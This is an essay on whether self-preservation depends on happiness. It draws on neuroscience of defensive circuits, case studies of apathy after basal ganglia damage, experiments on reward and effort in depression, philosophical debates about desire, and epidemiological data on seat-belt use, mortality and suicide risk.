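The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux thinks it was a mistake to call the amygdala a fear system, though he once did so himself. *As soon as there was life, there was danger* (LeDoux, 2022) argues that humans inherited a "defensive survival circuit" from their animal ancestors. The circuit detects a threat and starts the behaviour and bodily changes that deal with it. *The risks of unconcern* quotes his description of how such circuits work. Some responses gain priority while other activities stop, the body becomes aroused, attention narrows, and the animal forms memories of what happened. None of these steps requires conscious fear, which LeDoux attributes to thinking circuits in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. He notes that living things could detect and respond to danger perhaps before nervous systems existed.

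If he is right, the woman at the kerb steps back because a circuit detected the car, and any fear she feels does not cause the movement. Unpleasant feeling would then play no part in the quickest kinds of self-preservation, and hedonism could not explain them.

S.M.'s case fits this view only partly. LeDoux can explain why she panicked, because he thinks the amygdala doesn't produce conscious fear. But she lost the feeling of fear along with the defensive reactions. The simplest explanation on his view is that the cortex normally builds fear partly from the survival circuit's signals, and that her cortex received no such signals about the snakes.

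LeDoux's critics disagree with him about feeling in different ways. Jaak Panksepp, who studied emotion in rats, held that in both rats and people, the same deep brain circuits produce defensive behaviour and the experience of fear. *Putting the “mental” back in “mental disorders”* describes his theory as one reason researchers came to use "fear" for both. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio thinks that subjective experience probably began several hundred million years ago. Berridge accuses LeDoux of a double standard for accepting other people's reports of their feelings without scientific certainty but demanding certainty for animals.

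Even if all three critics are right that animals feel fear, it doesn't follow that the feeling makes them flee. A circuit could produce both the flight and the fear, much as the Stoics thought that pleasure accompanies health without causing it. Berridge himself believes that emotional reactions can happen without feeling, and cites an experiment in which researchers showed thirsty volunteers happy, angry or neutral faces too briefly to notice. After happy faces, the volunteers drank more of a fruit drink and were willing to pay more for it than after neutral ones. After angry faces, they drank and offered less. Their ratings of their own mood didn't change.

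The case that self-protection needs feeling is stronger when there is time to plan. Dickinson's rats changed some of their goals only after tasting the sugar water again, though a reaction they didn't feel might have been enough to cause the change. People often act on what they expect to feel. A man who dreads the dentist may cancel an appointment a week ahead, when no drill is present for a survival circuit to detect. LeDoux's argument applies much better to stepping back from the kerb than to decisions like this.

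### Inert but not sad

Damage to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help start actions, can leave a person conscious, intelligent and almost completely inactive. One name for this condition is auto-activation deficit. *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* (Habib, 2004) describes a retired police officer, aged 64, who developed it over two or three weeks. He made no plans and seemed to want nothing. He never asked for food, even after more than 24 hours without eating, and he ate dishes he had once disliked as readily as his old favourites. When doctors asked about his mood, he reported no sadness or anxiety.

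A university professor of 60 had small strokes in the same part of the brain. He had been energetic, started work at three in the morning, and loved gardening and good food. Afterwards he could sit silently in front of his neurologist until someone asked him a question, which he would answer sensibly. When asked what he had been thinking about, he always answered "nothing". He had no appetite and told his doctors, "I only eat by principle." He stayed like this for more than seven years and never seemed bored, anxious or depressed.

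Other patients have come to harm. Habib retells the case of a 19-year-old woman whose parents left her under an umbrella on a beach. The shade moved during the day, but she stayed where she was, and her parents found her badly sunburned. According to Scientific American's account of what seems to be the same case, she felt the heat.

*Drowning Mr. M*, in Scientific American, describes the best-known case. Mr. M dived into his pool on a hot day, took a few strokes and stopped. As he sank, he realised he was drowning and was oddly untroubled. He knew he could save himself but didn't feel moved to. When he saw his daughter diving in to rescue him, he swam to the surface. He later told his family that he just hadn't wanted to swim any more. Doctors found two tumours in his brain, the larger pressing on the basal ganglia.

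The details of Mr. M's story may not be exact, because it comes from a magazine that cites no clinical report of his case and gives the sunburned woman's age as 18 instead of 19. He may also have had trouble moving. *Why People With Parkinson's Disease Experience Near‐Drowning* (Tosserams, Nijkrake and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey of 309 people with Parkinson's, which also affects the basal ganglia, in which 49.1% reported having nearly drowned. But difficulty moving would not explain why he felt so calm or why he said he hadn't wanted to swim.

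Habib thinks these patients have lost a link between feeling and action. In his model, the amygdala and nearby regions register how good or bad something is, and a loop through the basal ganglia turns this into movement, speech and thought. If the loop fails on both sides of the brain, the patient can still act when someone tells him to, but he does little on his own initiative. Schmidt and colleagues tested a similar idea in *Disconnecting force from money* (2008). They asked patients to squeeze a handgrip, sometimes with a specified force and sometimes to win money, and concluded that the damage had disconnected the patients' actions from their evaluation of the reward.

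Dopamine seems to matter here too. *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* describes KD, a 41-year-old man who lost his job after two strokes and couldn't rouse himself to claim unemployment benefit. He spent most days at home waiting for his flatmates to come back and cook. He didn't complain of low mood. Treatment that raised his dopamine made him respond to rewards again. Without treatment the outlook is often poor, and *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* reports that long-term studies have found little recovery of self-started action.

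These patients stop protecting themselves without being miserable, so unhappiness can't be the only thing that weakens self-preservation. But many of them also show and report little emotion, so they aren't a clear example of people who stop wanting things but still feel normally. A retired teacher with the syndrome said that her nephew's death was tragic but no longer a big deal to her. A hedonist could say that these patients do nothing because nothing feels good or bad enough to move them. That explanation fits Mr. M quite well, since he was not distressed by drowning. His case fits the inferential hedonist's theory less well if he still believed that he had a pleasant life to go back to, but the magazine doesn't report whether he did.

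### Does staying alive need enjoyment?

Of the three, pain matters most for injury. It makes a child notice that she is hurt and rest, and other people's care can replace it only in part. Wanting matters most for actions a creature must start itself, such as finding food or moving into the shade. Other people can keep a person who has lost it alive, as KD's flatmates and Mr. M's daughter did, but a mouse that has lost it will die unless someone feeds or treats it.

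There is much less evidence that any part of self-preservation needs enjoyment at the time. Rats can eat more without liking food more, and no experiment described here stopped an animal from eating by removing only its enjoyment. The closest human case is the professor, who kept eating for seven years although he said he did things without any liking for them.

His case is a problem for the view that people eat only for pleasure or relief. It is easier to reconcile with reinforcement hedonism, which predicts that his appetite would disappear along with his enjoyment, as it did. He kept eating out of principle, or perhaps out of a habit of sixty years, and both could have begun when he loved food. His case doesn't show whether someone who had never enjoyed eating would have formed either.

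## What does depression do to pleasure and motivation?

The objection from depression uses the illness as a natural experiment, on the assumption that depression removes a person's happiness and leaves the rest of her mind much the same. Any change in how she protects her life must then come from the lost happiness. If depression also changes what she learns, what she expects and how readily she acts, the experiment is much harder to interpret. For example, a depressed man may stop cooking for himself for reasons that have little to do with happiness.

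Anhedonia alone can take several forms. A person may not enjoy things when she gets them, may not expect to enjoy them, may be slow to learn what is rewarding, or may not find rewards worth the work. *Reconsidering anhedonia in depression* (Treadway and Zald, 2011) introduced the term "decisional anhedonia" for the symptom's effect on choices about rewards.

### Sugar water and snacks

The simplest test of enjoyment uses sugar water. As *A Review of Translational Behavioral Assays in Depression Research* describes it, volunteers hold a solution in their mouths for five seconds, spit it out and rate how pleasant it was. *Sucrose Preference Test as a Measure of Anhedonic Behavior* reports that depressed patients show the usual preference for sugar and tend to rate strong solutions as more pleasant than healthy people do. We would not expect this if depression removed the capacity for pleasure.

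*Taste dysfunction as a predictor of depression in schizophrenia* pools four studies with 222 participants. Healthy people rated sugar solutions about half a standard deviation more pleasant than depressed people did, but the results varied so widely between studies that the difference may be due to chance. So nobody has shown that depression makes sugar taste less pleasant, but a moderate effect is still possible.

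Schulz, Klaus and colleagues measured wanting and liking in the same people in *Blunted anticipation, but not consummation, of food rewards in depression* (2026). About a hundred volunteers, half of them with depression, rated snacks such as cookies, pretzels and raisins, first from photographs, then with the food in front of them, and then while eating it. Patients liked the snacks as much as healthy volunteers did at every stage. They wanted the snacks less when looking at the photographs, by about five points on a 100-point scale, but this gap closed once the food was in front of them. The patient who has no desire to cook but enjoys her sister's meal may therefore be fairly typical.

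These patients were well enough to spend a morning in a laboratory, and people with the most severe depression may have lost more. *Altered food liking in depression is driven by macronutrient composition* also suggests that depression changes how much people like some foods. According to *Reward Processing in Depression*, brain scans show that the striatum, a region involved in reward, responds less in depressed people when they learn that they have won something. In adolescents, this weaker response appeared before they became depressed. It could mean that people enjoyed winning less, but the striatum is also involved in wanting and learning, so we can't tell from the scans whether they did.

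### Learning from rewards

Halahakoon, Kieslich and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Processing Behavior in Depressed Participants Relative to Healthy Volunteers*, pooled 48 studies with 1,767 depressed and 1,387 healthy participants. They sorted nearly all the tasks into four kinds. The last column of the table gives the chance that a randomly chosen healthy person would respond more to reward, or learn faster from it, than a randomly chosen depressed person. If depression made no difference, the chance would be 50%. These chances were calculated from the paper's averages, assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

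| What the task measured | Studies | Difference in standard deviations | Chance that the healthy person does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaning towards the answer that pays more often | 6 | 0.64 | 68% |
| Learning from wins and losses which choice is best | 20 | 0.35 | 60% |
| Weighing known prizes, odds and costs | 9 | 0.31 | 59% |
| Reacting faster when a reward is at stake | 12 | 0.08 | 52% |

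The difference in reaction speed may be due to chance. The other three are more likely to be real, but they are averages, and many depressed people do better than many healthy ones. The true differences may also be smaller, because the review found signs that some studies with negative results were not published. The average study had 33 people per group, but a reliable one would need about 133. *From movement to motivation* adds that many learning tasks can't distinguish someone who learns slowly from someone who places little value on the reward.

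A problem with learning from pleasure would matter to reinforcement hedonism. A depressed woman might enjoy her sister's cooking but learn little from the enjoyment, and so want the next meal no more than before. Her desires could then fade even though she could still feel pleasure.

### How much is an apple worth?

Staying alive takes work, so the most relevant experiments measure how much effort people will make for a reward. Treadway, Buckholtz and colleagues (2009) introduced the best-known task of this kind in *Worth the ‘EEfRT’?*, a study of 61 students. In each round, the player chooses between an easy job and a hard one. *When effort pays off* describes the easy job as 30 button presses with the index finger of the dominant hand, and the hard job as 100 presses with the little finger of the other hand.

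The easy job pays $1 and the hard job between $1.24 and $4.30. Players also see the chance that the round will pay out, which is 12%, 50% or 88%. When the hard job pays $4.30, it adds $3.30 to the prize. That is worth $2.90 on average when the chance of payment is 88%, but only 40 cents when it is 12%. A player who wants money and dislikes effort should therefore save the hard job for rounds that are likely to pay out.

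Treadway, Bossaller and colleagues (2012), in *Effort-based decision-making in major depressive disorder*, gave this task to patients with depression. The patients chose the hard job less often than healthy volunteers did and made less use of information about the size of the prize and the odds. Patients whose current episode had lasted longer did worse.

The patients may have cared less about money or been more put off by the effort. Valton, Mkrtchian and colleagues (2025) point out in *A computational approach to understanding effort-based decision-making in depression* that the task can't separate these explanations, because it never offers a large prize for little work or a small prize for a lot. Most earlier studies also included patients on antidepressants, which may themselves dull the response to reward.

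Valton and colleagues used a different game, with players who were not taking medication. In each offer, the player saw a tree with 3, 6, 9 or 12 apples and decided whether to squeeze a handle to win them. The squeeze required 20, 40, 60 or 80% of the player's strongest grip. Each player got 80 offers, five of each combination. Forty-one players had depression, 46 had recovered from it, 36 were healthy but had a close relative with depression, and 57 were healthy with no such family history.

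The depressed and recovered players together accepted fewer offers than the others. To find out why, the researchers compared 70 mathematical models of the choices. In the best one, a player's readiness to accept is a general willingness to make an effort, plus an amount that rises with the number of apples, minus an amount that rises with the force required. Only the general willingness was lower in the depressed and recovered players. They responded to extra apples and extra force as much as the other players did.

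The difference was modest. Considered separately, the currently depressed players differed clearly from the healthy relatives but not from the other healthy group. Still, the result is a problem for the depression objection. If the result is right, people with depression respond normally to what they are offered but are less ready to act at all. Recovered players were also less ready to act, so current unhappiness can't be the whole explanation. They may have been like this before they became ill, or the illness may have had a lasting effect.

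Tiredness could also affect motivation. In *Fatigue Symptoms Influence Effort-Based Decision-Making in Major Depressive Disorder*, Steward, Culbreth and colleagues (2026) link it to choices about mental effort, though they tested only 18 patients. Anhedonia seems to matter more for physical effort. *Physical- and Cognitive-Effort-Based Decision-Making in Depression* reports that, among 44 patients, those with worse anhedonia were less willing to make a physical effort, but not a mental one.

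### Expecting the worst

Valton and colleagues suggest that depressed players may turn down offers because they lack confidence that they will succeed. Expectations matter even more to inferential hedonism and to the deliberative version of the happiness claim. ICD-11 lists hopelessness as a symptom of depression, so we should expect depressed people to make gloomy forecasts, but those forecasts could still be accurate.

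Some depressed people underestimate how much they will enjoy things. The philosopher Ian Tully, in *Depression and the Problem of Absent Desires*, cites research in which some depressed people expected little or no enjoyment from activities but enjoyed them once they did them. Valton and colleagues list further studies, including two of everyday life, in which depressed people's pleasure in the moment seemed fairly well preserved.

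In the snack study, however, patients shown photographs of the snacks reported liking the snacks as much as healthy volunteers did, but wanting them less. They seem to have known that they liked the food without feeling drawn to it. Expecting little pleasure may therefore explain why a depressed person turns down a party better than it explains why she skips lunch.

A laboratory session can't test a severely depressed person's prediction that she will never feel better. But the prediction is usually false, since most episodes of depression end and treatment helps many people. An inferential hedonist can say that her wish to live weakens because she wrongly believes she won't be happy again. Her loss of hope would then support the hedonist's theory of motivation without being good evidence about her future.

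### An equation for momentary happiness

Expectations also affect how happy people are from one moment to the next. In 2014 the neuroscientist Robb Rutledge and his colleagues asked people playing a gambling game, every few rounds, how happy they were. The answers depended less on how much the players had won overall than on whether they were doing better than expected. Leaving out a term for rounds in which the player takes a safe payment, their equation is:

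H(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σⱼ γ^(t−j) EVⱼ + w₂ Σⱼ γ^(t−j) RPEⱼ

The symbols are:

- *H(t)*, the player's happiness after round *t*
- *w₀*, her baseline, or how happy she is apart from the game
- *EVⱼ*, the average payout she could expect from the gamble in round *j*
- *RPEⱼ*, the surprise in that round, which is what she got minus what she expected
- *w₁* and *w₂*, how strongly expectations and surprises affect her
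- *γ*, a number between 0 and 1 that makes older rounds count for less

The sums run over every round so far. Suppose that a player's baseline is 50 on a 100-point scale, that *w₁* is 2, *w₂* is 4 and *γ* is 0.5, and that each gamble gives her an even chance of £10 or nothing, so she expects £5. If she wins the first round, the surprise is +5 and her happiness is 80, which is the baseline of 50 plus 10 for the expectation and 20 for the surprise. If she then loses the second, her happiness falls to 55. If she had lost first and won second, she would have finished at 75 with the same £10, because recent surprises count for more.

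If her baseline drops to 30, every figure falls by 20, but the ups and downs stay the same size. Rutledge's group found something close to this when they studied depression in 2017. People with more depressive symptoms had a lower baseline, but surprises still raised and lowered their mood about as much as other people's. Their brains also responded normally to surprises, which differs from the average result in *Reward Processing in Depression*. We can't infer from small wins in a game how someone with very severe depression would react to a grandchild's birth, but the findings suggest that an unhappy person can still respond to good news.

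The baseline is the part of happiness that matters most in depression, but the equation doesn't explain why it is low. The baseline is just the part that wins and losses in the game don't account for. The equation does imply that pessimists should often be pleasantly surprised. If the player had expected only £2 from the first gamble, winning £10 would have taken her happiness to 86 instead of 80. But she has to play to be surprised, and a depressed person who stays at home will miss most of the events that would have gone better than she expected.

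The psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier proposed a similar theory about goals that take months or years. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse summarises it in *Explaining depression* as the view that mood depends mainly on how fast people are approaching their goals, and much less on what they already have. A student with poor but improving marks may be in a better mood than one whose excellent marks are falling. If this is right, mood is a poor guide to how good a life is.

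Like Spinoza's definition of sadness, a simple version of this theory can't explain a mood that stays low while nothing changes. Nesse's own account avoids this problem, because he thinks a lack of progress is enough to keep someone's mood low as long as she still has the goal.

### Giving up on goals

Nesse argues that natural selection left people with a capacity for low mood because low mood takes effort away from failing projects. As the evening cools, a bumblebee eventually uses more energy gathering food than it gains, so it does best to stop and wait. People's choices are harder because they pursue many goals at once. When a project stalls, low mood makes a person hold back and look for another way to succeed. If she finds none, she loses interest and puts her effort into something else.

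Nesse doesn't think severe depression is useful. He thinks it can develop when someone can't give up a goal she can't reach, such as winning the affection of a cold husband. He also compares low mood to pain, which doctors rightly relieve even when it is a normal response to an injury.

Some evidence fits his view. Studies have found that people who want children become more distressed as they realise they won't have any, and that their distress drops abruptly when they give up the goal. Symptoms also vary with the cause. Bereavement and romantic break-ups tend to bring sadness, guilt and loss of appetite, while failure and chronic stress tend to bring fatigue and long sleep. We would expect fatigue after a failure if low mood exists to save effort.

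The writer Andrew Solomon's depression fits Nesse's theory badly. Solomon had dreamed all his life of publishing a novel, but when his first one came out to good reviews, he felt nothing. Nesse, who allows that depression sometimes starts without any failing goal, could reply that Solomon's mood system had malfunctioned. But if every awkward case counts as a malfunction, the theory becomes hard to test. It is also hard to see how losing interest in everything at once could be useful, since giving up lunch doesn't leave more energy for other things the way giving up a hopeless career does.

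A foraging experiment raises another problem. Ecologists have shown that an animal should leave a patch of food once it yields less than the average elsewhere. If low mood helps people abandon failing projects, we might expect depressed people to leave early. *Major depression symptom severity associations with willingness to exert effort* (2024) found that patients with worse symptoms stayed until the rewards had fallen further. Nesse could answer that staying makes sense for someone who expects little elsewhere, but this would mean that low mood can also keep people in bad situations.

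Other researchers suggest that depression evolved to signal submission to a rival, to win help from others or to focus the mind on a social problem. The behavioural scientist Daniel Nettle objects that serious depression is rarely useful, and Nesse agrees. The most direct test of whether milder low mood is useful would be to compare ordinary people with people who can't feel low, but nobody has done this yet.

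If Nesse is right, low mood evolved because it stopped our ancestors from wasting effort they needed for other things, and people with low mood haven't lost the wish to live. A woman who stops putting effort into her career may want to live as much as ever. If she also stops looking after herself, her low mood has become excessive, but she may still care whether she lives.

### Neglect without a wish to die

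Solomon also described how hard it became to eat. He would think that he ought to have lunch, and then that he would have to get the food out, put it on a plate, cut it up, chew it and swallow it. Nothing in this description suggests that he wanted to go without food, but each step seemed to take too much effort. This is closer to the results of the effort experiments than to a loss of taste.

Severe depression can lead to self-neglect in several other ways. A person may lose their appetite and forget to eat. Poor concentration makes it easy to miss a doctor's appointment. Exhaustion can make a shower feel impossible, and someone who thinks she is worthless may feel that she doesn't deserve care. None of this requires a wish to die, so neglect alone doesn't show that someone has one. Neglect can still be dangerous, so it is a reason to get help quickly.

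In the snack study, patients' interest in food recovered once it was in front of them, so a friend may be able to help by bringing a meal and staying to share it. This removes most of the steps that Solomon found so hard. A therapy called behavioural activation also helps people act before they feel like it, by having them plan activities in advance and do them because they are on the schedule, much as the professor with damaged basal ganglia kept eating "by principle".

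### Lost desires or blocked desires?

Philosophers have argued about whether depressed people still want the things they no longer pursue. Michael Stocker (1979) pointed out that tiredness, illness, apathy or despair can leave people less and less moved by what they still believe to be good. Alfred Mele (1996) gave the example of a woman who had cared for her sick uncle for years, then became clinically depressed after her husband and children died in an accident. She still believes she ought to help her uncle but no longer has any motivation to, a condition Mele calls listlessness.

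A listless person might judge that it would be good to go on living but feel no motivation to do so. If wishing requires motivation, she has lost the wish to live. Her judgement can still protect her, though. She may accept a friend's offer to drive her to the doctor because she thinks she should go, and the trip may take little effort.

Tully goes further than Stocker and Mele, arguing that very severe depression can remove desires altogether. His target is the view that a life goes well or badly only because the person's desires are satisfied or frustrated:

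1. If this view is true, nothing can be good or bad for a person who has no desires.
2. Some severely depressed people have no desires.
3. These people are very badly off, and help would benefit them.
4. So the view is false.

For the second step, Tully relies on the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl, who survived the Nazi concentration camps. Frankl described prisoners who stopped getting up, ignored mealtimes and no longer reacted even to threats. Tully takes them to have lost every desire, including the desire for freedom. But these prisoners were starved and exhausted, and starvation alone can make people apathetic. Their inactivity also doesn't prove that they wanted nothing, since a person can want something badly and be unable to act.

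Tully proposes a way depression could destroy a desire. Someone enjoys an activity less, so she expects less from it and has less motivation to do it. After many repetitions, she stops wanting to do it. Reinforcement hedonists would expect a desire to fade in this way. But the process starts with a loss of enjoyment, and the taste and snack studies mostly did not find one. This process may occur in patients who really have stopped enjoying things, but it is unlikely to explain most of the loss of motivation in depression.

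Tully also considers the reply that depression only masks desires, since most of them come back when people recover and it would be strange if they had all formed again from nothing. He answers that some desires never return and that recovery is slow enough for a person to rebuild the others. He compares desires to a vase's fragility, which is only masked if the vase survives a fall because it was packed in foam, but is lost if the vase survives because its internal structure has changed.

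Nobody can yet tell from the brain whether a depressed person's wish to live has been masked or lost. A wish that comes back quickly during treatment was probably masked, while one that returns only after years of new friendships and new work might have been lost.

Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being*, replies to Tully that desires can stay strong and still fail to motivate. One example is a father who wanted to be well enough for his son's wedding. He had always hated the idea of electroconvulsive therapy, but he had it to prepare for the wedding. It didn't help, and on the day he couldn't get out of bed. He said it broke his heart. If depression had destroyed his desire to go, he would have had no reason to be heartbroken.

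According to Mariqueo-Russell, most people in the father's position report that they can't get themselves to act, not that they dread acting. It would therefore be a mistake to describe most of them as wanting to act but being even more averse to the strain. This fits the apple game, where extra effort deterred depressed players no more than anyone else. If the wish to live is like the father's wish to go, it can be strong even in someone who does almost nothing to look after herself.

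Mariqueo-Russell accepts that depression sometimes destroys desires too, and that a few people may have none or almost none. A harder case for him is Jane, a fictional patient whom the philosopher Andrew Spaid based partly on what people with depression have written. Jane knows treatment would restore her normal life and its usual joys, but she refuses it because she thinks nothing is worth doing. Mariqueo-Russell suggests that she may want to be badly off, though he admits this sounds contrived. It seems more likely that she has stopped caring about happiness for now. People who see no point in treatment when they begin it can still recover and regain their interest in life.

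The difference between Jane and the father matters because the depression objection applies only to someone who still wants to be happy. The father does, but his day in bed isn't evidence that the desire for happiness is unrelated to staying alive, because at that moment none of his desires could get him to act. Jane no longer wants to be happy. If the desire for happiness is what makes people want to live, we would expect her to care less about living, so a case like hers can't count against the happiness claim.

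## How closely does the wish to live follow happiness?

The father who longed to attend his son's wedding and the fictional patient who saw no point in treatment show how depression can affect desire, but not how often it does. Researchers have compared large groups to find out how reliably unhappy people protect their lives. Few large surveys ask people how much they want to live, so most of these studies measure something that should depend on that wish, such as seat belt use or deaths by suicide.

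### Seat belts and accidents

Fastening a seat belt takes a second and protects against sudden death, so people who care more about living should do it more often. Goudie, Mukherjee and colleagues (2012), in *Happiness as a driver of risk-avoiding behavior*, derive this prediction from a model in which a person chooses how much effort, *a*, to put into safety:

EU = p(a) · u + (1 − p(a)) · v − c(a)

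The other symbols are:

- *EU*, the benefit, or utility, that she can expect overall
- *p(a)*, her chance of staying alive, which rises with her effort
- *u*, the value to her of being alive
- *v*, the value she places on being dead
- *c(a)*, what the effort costs her

She does best when p′(a)(u − v) = c′(a), the point at which the effort of a little more care would reduce her utility by as much as the added safety raised it. The gain from care depends on the gap between *u* and *v*, so someone who enjoys life more should take more care. Suppose a seat belt raises her chance of surviving a drive by one in a million, and fastening it lowers her utility by one unit. She should fasten it if the gap is more than a million units, so she should still fasten it if she becomes less happy and the gap shrinks from three million units to two million. So even in this model, a large loss of happiness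 may not visibly change what she does.

Goudie and colleagues compare their approach to Hamermesh and Soss's theory of suicide, and it shares that theory's weakness, since utility may not be happiness. They tested their approach on 313,354 Americans who answered a telephone survey in 2008. Of the people who were very satisfied with their lives, 86.7% said they always wore a seat belt, compared with 77.2% of those who were very dissatisfied. In the first group 1.2% said they never wore one, compared with 4.7% in the second. After the researchers allowed for age, sex, income, education, marital status and state of residence, more satisfied people still wore belts more often, with an odds ratio of 1.383. In two further models, the difference in the chance of always wearing a belt was 5 to 7 percentage points.

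So the link is weak. More than three-quarters of the least satisfied people said they wore a seat belt on every trip. They may have hoped for better times, feared injury or a fine, or acted from habit.

Other traits could also produce the link. Conscientious people tend to be both more satisfied and more careful, and people who like to make a good impression may overstate their satisfaction and their carefulness. To get round this, the researchers looked at 5,514 people who had lost a husband or wife by the age of 60. They reasoned that bereavement makes people less satisfied but shouldn't otherwise affect whether they wear a seat belt. The result again suggested that lower satisfaction reduces belt use. But, as they admit, a widow may have lost the person who used to remind her to wear one. Couples who never wear belts are also more likely to lose a partner in a crash.

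Their second data set covered 13,027 young Americans. Of those who were very dissatisfied with their lives in 2001, 14.7% reported in 2008 that they had been in a road accident in the past year, compared with 9.5% of the very satisfied. The odds of an accident were about 10% lower for each step up a five-point satisfaction scale. The accidents can't have caused the earlier dissatisfaction, but poor sleep or heavy drinking could have contributed to both.

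Agitation may affect risk-taking more than sadness does. Goudie and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which people took more destructive risks when an unpleasant mood came with high arousal, but not when they were merely sad. If the same is true of driving, agitation might make drivers more reckless, but quiet depression might not.

### Twenty years in Finland

In 1975, 29,137 Finns aged 18 to 64, most of them twins, rated how interesting, happy, easy and lonely their lives were. Researchers combined the answers into a life satisfaction score and used the national death register to follow the group until the end of 1995. By then 182 of them, or 0.6%, had died by suicide, and 149 of these were men.

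About 32% of the people who died by suicide had been dissatisfied with their lives in 1975, compared with 18% of everyone else. Dissatisfied people had roughly three times the risk of satisfied people of the same age, and the few men with the worst scores had 14 times the risk. Of those men, 7.7% died by suicide.

The same numbers show only a loose link between dissatisfaction and suicide. Two-thirds of the people who died by suicide had not been dissatisfied in 1975, and about 99% of the dissatisfied people did not die by suicide. When the researchers adjusted for health, drinking, smoking, exercise, marital status and social class, dissatisfaction no longer predicted suicide. But this adjustment may understate the link. If unhappiness leads some people to drink heavily, and drinking raises their risk of suicide, then adjusting for drinking removes part of a real effect.

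The satisfaction score mixes happiness with boredom and loneliness, but the World Database of Happiness lists results for the happiness question alone. Of the people who later died by suicide, 81.9% had called themselves very or fairly happy or had been unable to say, compared with 92.2% of the others. Over the first ten years the risk ratio for unhappiness was about 35, but with so few deaths the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 193. Over the next ten years it fell to about 5. We would expect this drop if feelings near the time of death matter most, because people's answers in 1975 could not show how they would feel in 1990.

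Depression may account for much of the link. In 1990 some of the twins filled in a questionnaire about depressive symptoms, and nearly 83% of those with at least moderate depression were dissatisfied with their lives. A study of satisfaction can't separate unhappiness from the other effects of depression.

### Do happy people live longer?

If happiness made people look after themselves better, we would also expect happy people to live longer. They do, but mainly because they are healthier to begin with. Liu, Floud and colleagues (*Does happiness itself directly affect mortality?*, 2016) studied 719,671 British women, with a median age of 59, who had no history of heart disease, stroke, cancer or chronic lung disease. Over about ten years, 31,531 died.

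When the researchers allowed only for age, unhappy women had a death rate 29% higher than women who were happy most of the time. Once they also allowed for how healthy the women had felt at the start, the difference shrank to 2%. When they added lifestyle and other illnesses, the unhappy women's death rate was 2% lower than the happy women's. Either of the last two differences could be due to chance. Poor health makes people unhappy and also shortens their lives, so unhappy people die sooner even if their unhappiness does them no harm. *Happy people live longer because they are healthy people* reports a smaller study, with 1,337 deaths, in which the advantage of happier people disappeared after all the adjustments were made.

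The British result is weaker evidence about very unhappy people. Most of the women counted as unhappy had said they were happy "sometimes", and only about 1% of all respondents said "rarely or never". In addition, many of the deaths were from cancer, and wanting to live gives limited protection against that.

Happiness looks more strongly linked to deaths from injury, which depend more on what people do. *Unhappiness and mortality* cites Finnish research in which unhappy people were 2.8 times as likely to die from an unintentional injury over 15 years, partly because of how they lived. Dissatisfied Finnish men died from injury at three times the rate of satisfied men, but from disease at less than twice the rate. The same research found no similar pattern in women. Unhappiness may therefore make some people less careful but have little direct effect on how long a careful person lives.

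### Suicide in happy places

Daly, Oswald and colleagues (2011), in *Dark Contrasts*, found that happier American states tended to have higher suicide rates, the opposite of what we would expect if happiness protected people from suicide. They compared life satisfaction among 1.3 million Americans with suicide rates for the 50 states and the District of Columbia. The state with the highest life satisfaction had the ninth-highest suicide rate, while the state that ranked 45th for satisfaction had the lowest. After they adjusted for age, sex, race, education, income, marriage and employment, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.27. They found the same tendency among 21 Western countries.

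They suggest that people compare themselves with their neighbours. An unhappy person may feel worse if everyone around them seems content, just as some people mind a low income more when their friends are rich. The idea is compatible with the Finnish finding that unhappy individuals are at greater risk, but the effect of comparison would have to be large. If 20% of people are unhappy in one town and 10% in another, and suicide rates in both are 10 per 100,000 among happy people and 30 among unhappy people, the overall rate is 14 in the first town and 12 in the second. The happier town would have the higher rate only if the rate among its unhappy residents were above 50, so comparison would have to raise their risk by more than two-thirds.

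The pattern itself is also doubtful. The correlation between the rankings is 0.27, so satisfaction accounts for only about 7% of the variation in states' suicide rankings. Pendergast, Wadsworth and Kubrin (2019), in *Suicide in Happy Places*, object that people don't compare themselves with a whole state, and that the earlier study left out region and health. They repeated the analysis with 1,563 American counties and more control variables, and found no significant relationship. Daly and colleagues also mention a study of many more countries that found fewer suicides in the happier ones, though they suspect that differences in culture and in how countries record suicides explain part of this.

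The county study doesn't show that happy places protect people from suicide, either. Pendergast and colleagues think such places could help, for example because cheerful neighbours offer more support, but if they do, something must have cancelled out the benefit. They also describe the sociologist Émile Durkheim's older idea that close ties make suicide less likely by giving people commitments and obligations. These ties need not make anyone happier.

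### How often depression ends in suicide

For decades, textbooks stated that 15% of people with depression die by suicide. The figure came from a 1970 review, mostly of hospital patients, that measured suicides as a share of deaths, not of patients. Suppose 1,000 patients enter a study at age 35 and 20 of them die in the next five years, 5 by suicide. Suicide then accounts for 25% of the deaths, but it has killed only 0.5% of the patients, and most of the others will die of something else decades later.

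Counting patients gives much lower figures, which depend on the treatment they needed. The estimated lifetime risk of suicide is 2.2% in groups with mood disorders that include many outpatients, 4.0% among people hospitalized for a mood disorder, and 8.6% among those hospitalized because they were suicidal. For people without a mood disorder, it is below 0.5%. Isometsä (2020), in *Suicides in Mood Disorders in Psychiatric Settings in Nordic National Register–Based Studies*, reviewed 16 studies and found that 2% to 8% of hospital patients with depression had died by suicide.

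*Absolute risk of suicide after first hospital contact in mental disorder* (Nordentoft, Mortensen and Pedersen, 2011) followed 176,347 Danes from their first contact with specialist mental health services. Among the 46,233 with depression, 709, or 1.5%, died by suicide during the study. Many had joined the study recently, so the researchers also estimated that 6.67% of the men and 3.77% of the women would die by suicide within 36 years.

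People with depression who never need a specialist have a much lower risk of suicide. *Incidence of suicide within two years of a first diagnosis of depression* (Bailey, Schartau and colleagues, 2025) uses the records of British family doctors. *Gender differences in the association between smoking and the risk of suicide* covers 1.8 million people with depression in Korea. *Variations in Suicide Risk and Risk Factors After Hospitalization for Depression* (Aaltonen, Sund and colleagues, 2024) covers all 91,161 adults who left hospital in Finland after treatment for depression between 1996 and 2017. Some percentages below are calculated from the rates or totals in these studies.

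| People with depression | Period | Did not die by suicide | Died by suicide |
|---|---|---|---|
| British women after a first diagnosis | 2 years | 99.95% | 0.05% |
| British men after a first diagnosis | 2 years | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| Korean patients | about 7 years | 99.7% | 0.3% |
| Finnish patients after hospital treatment | up to 2 years after last leaving hospital | 97.8% | 2.2% |
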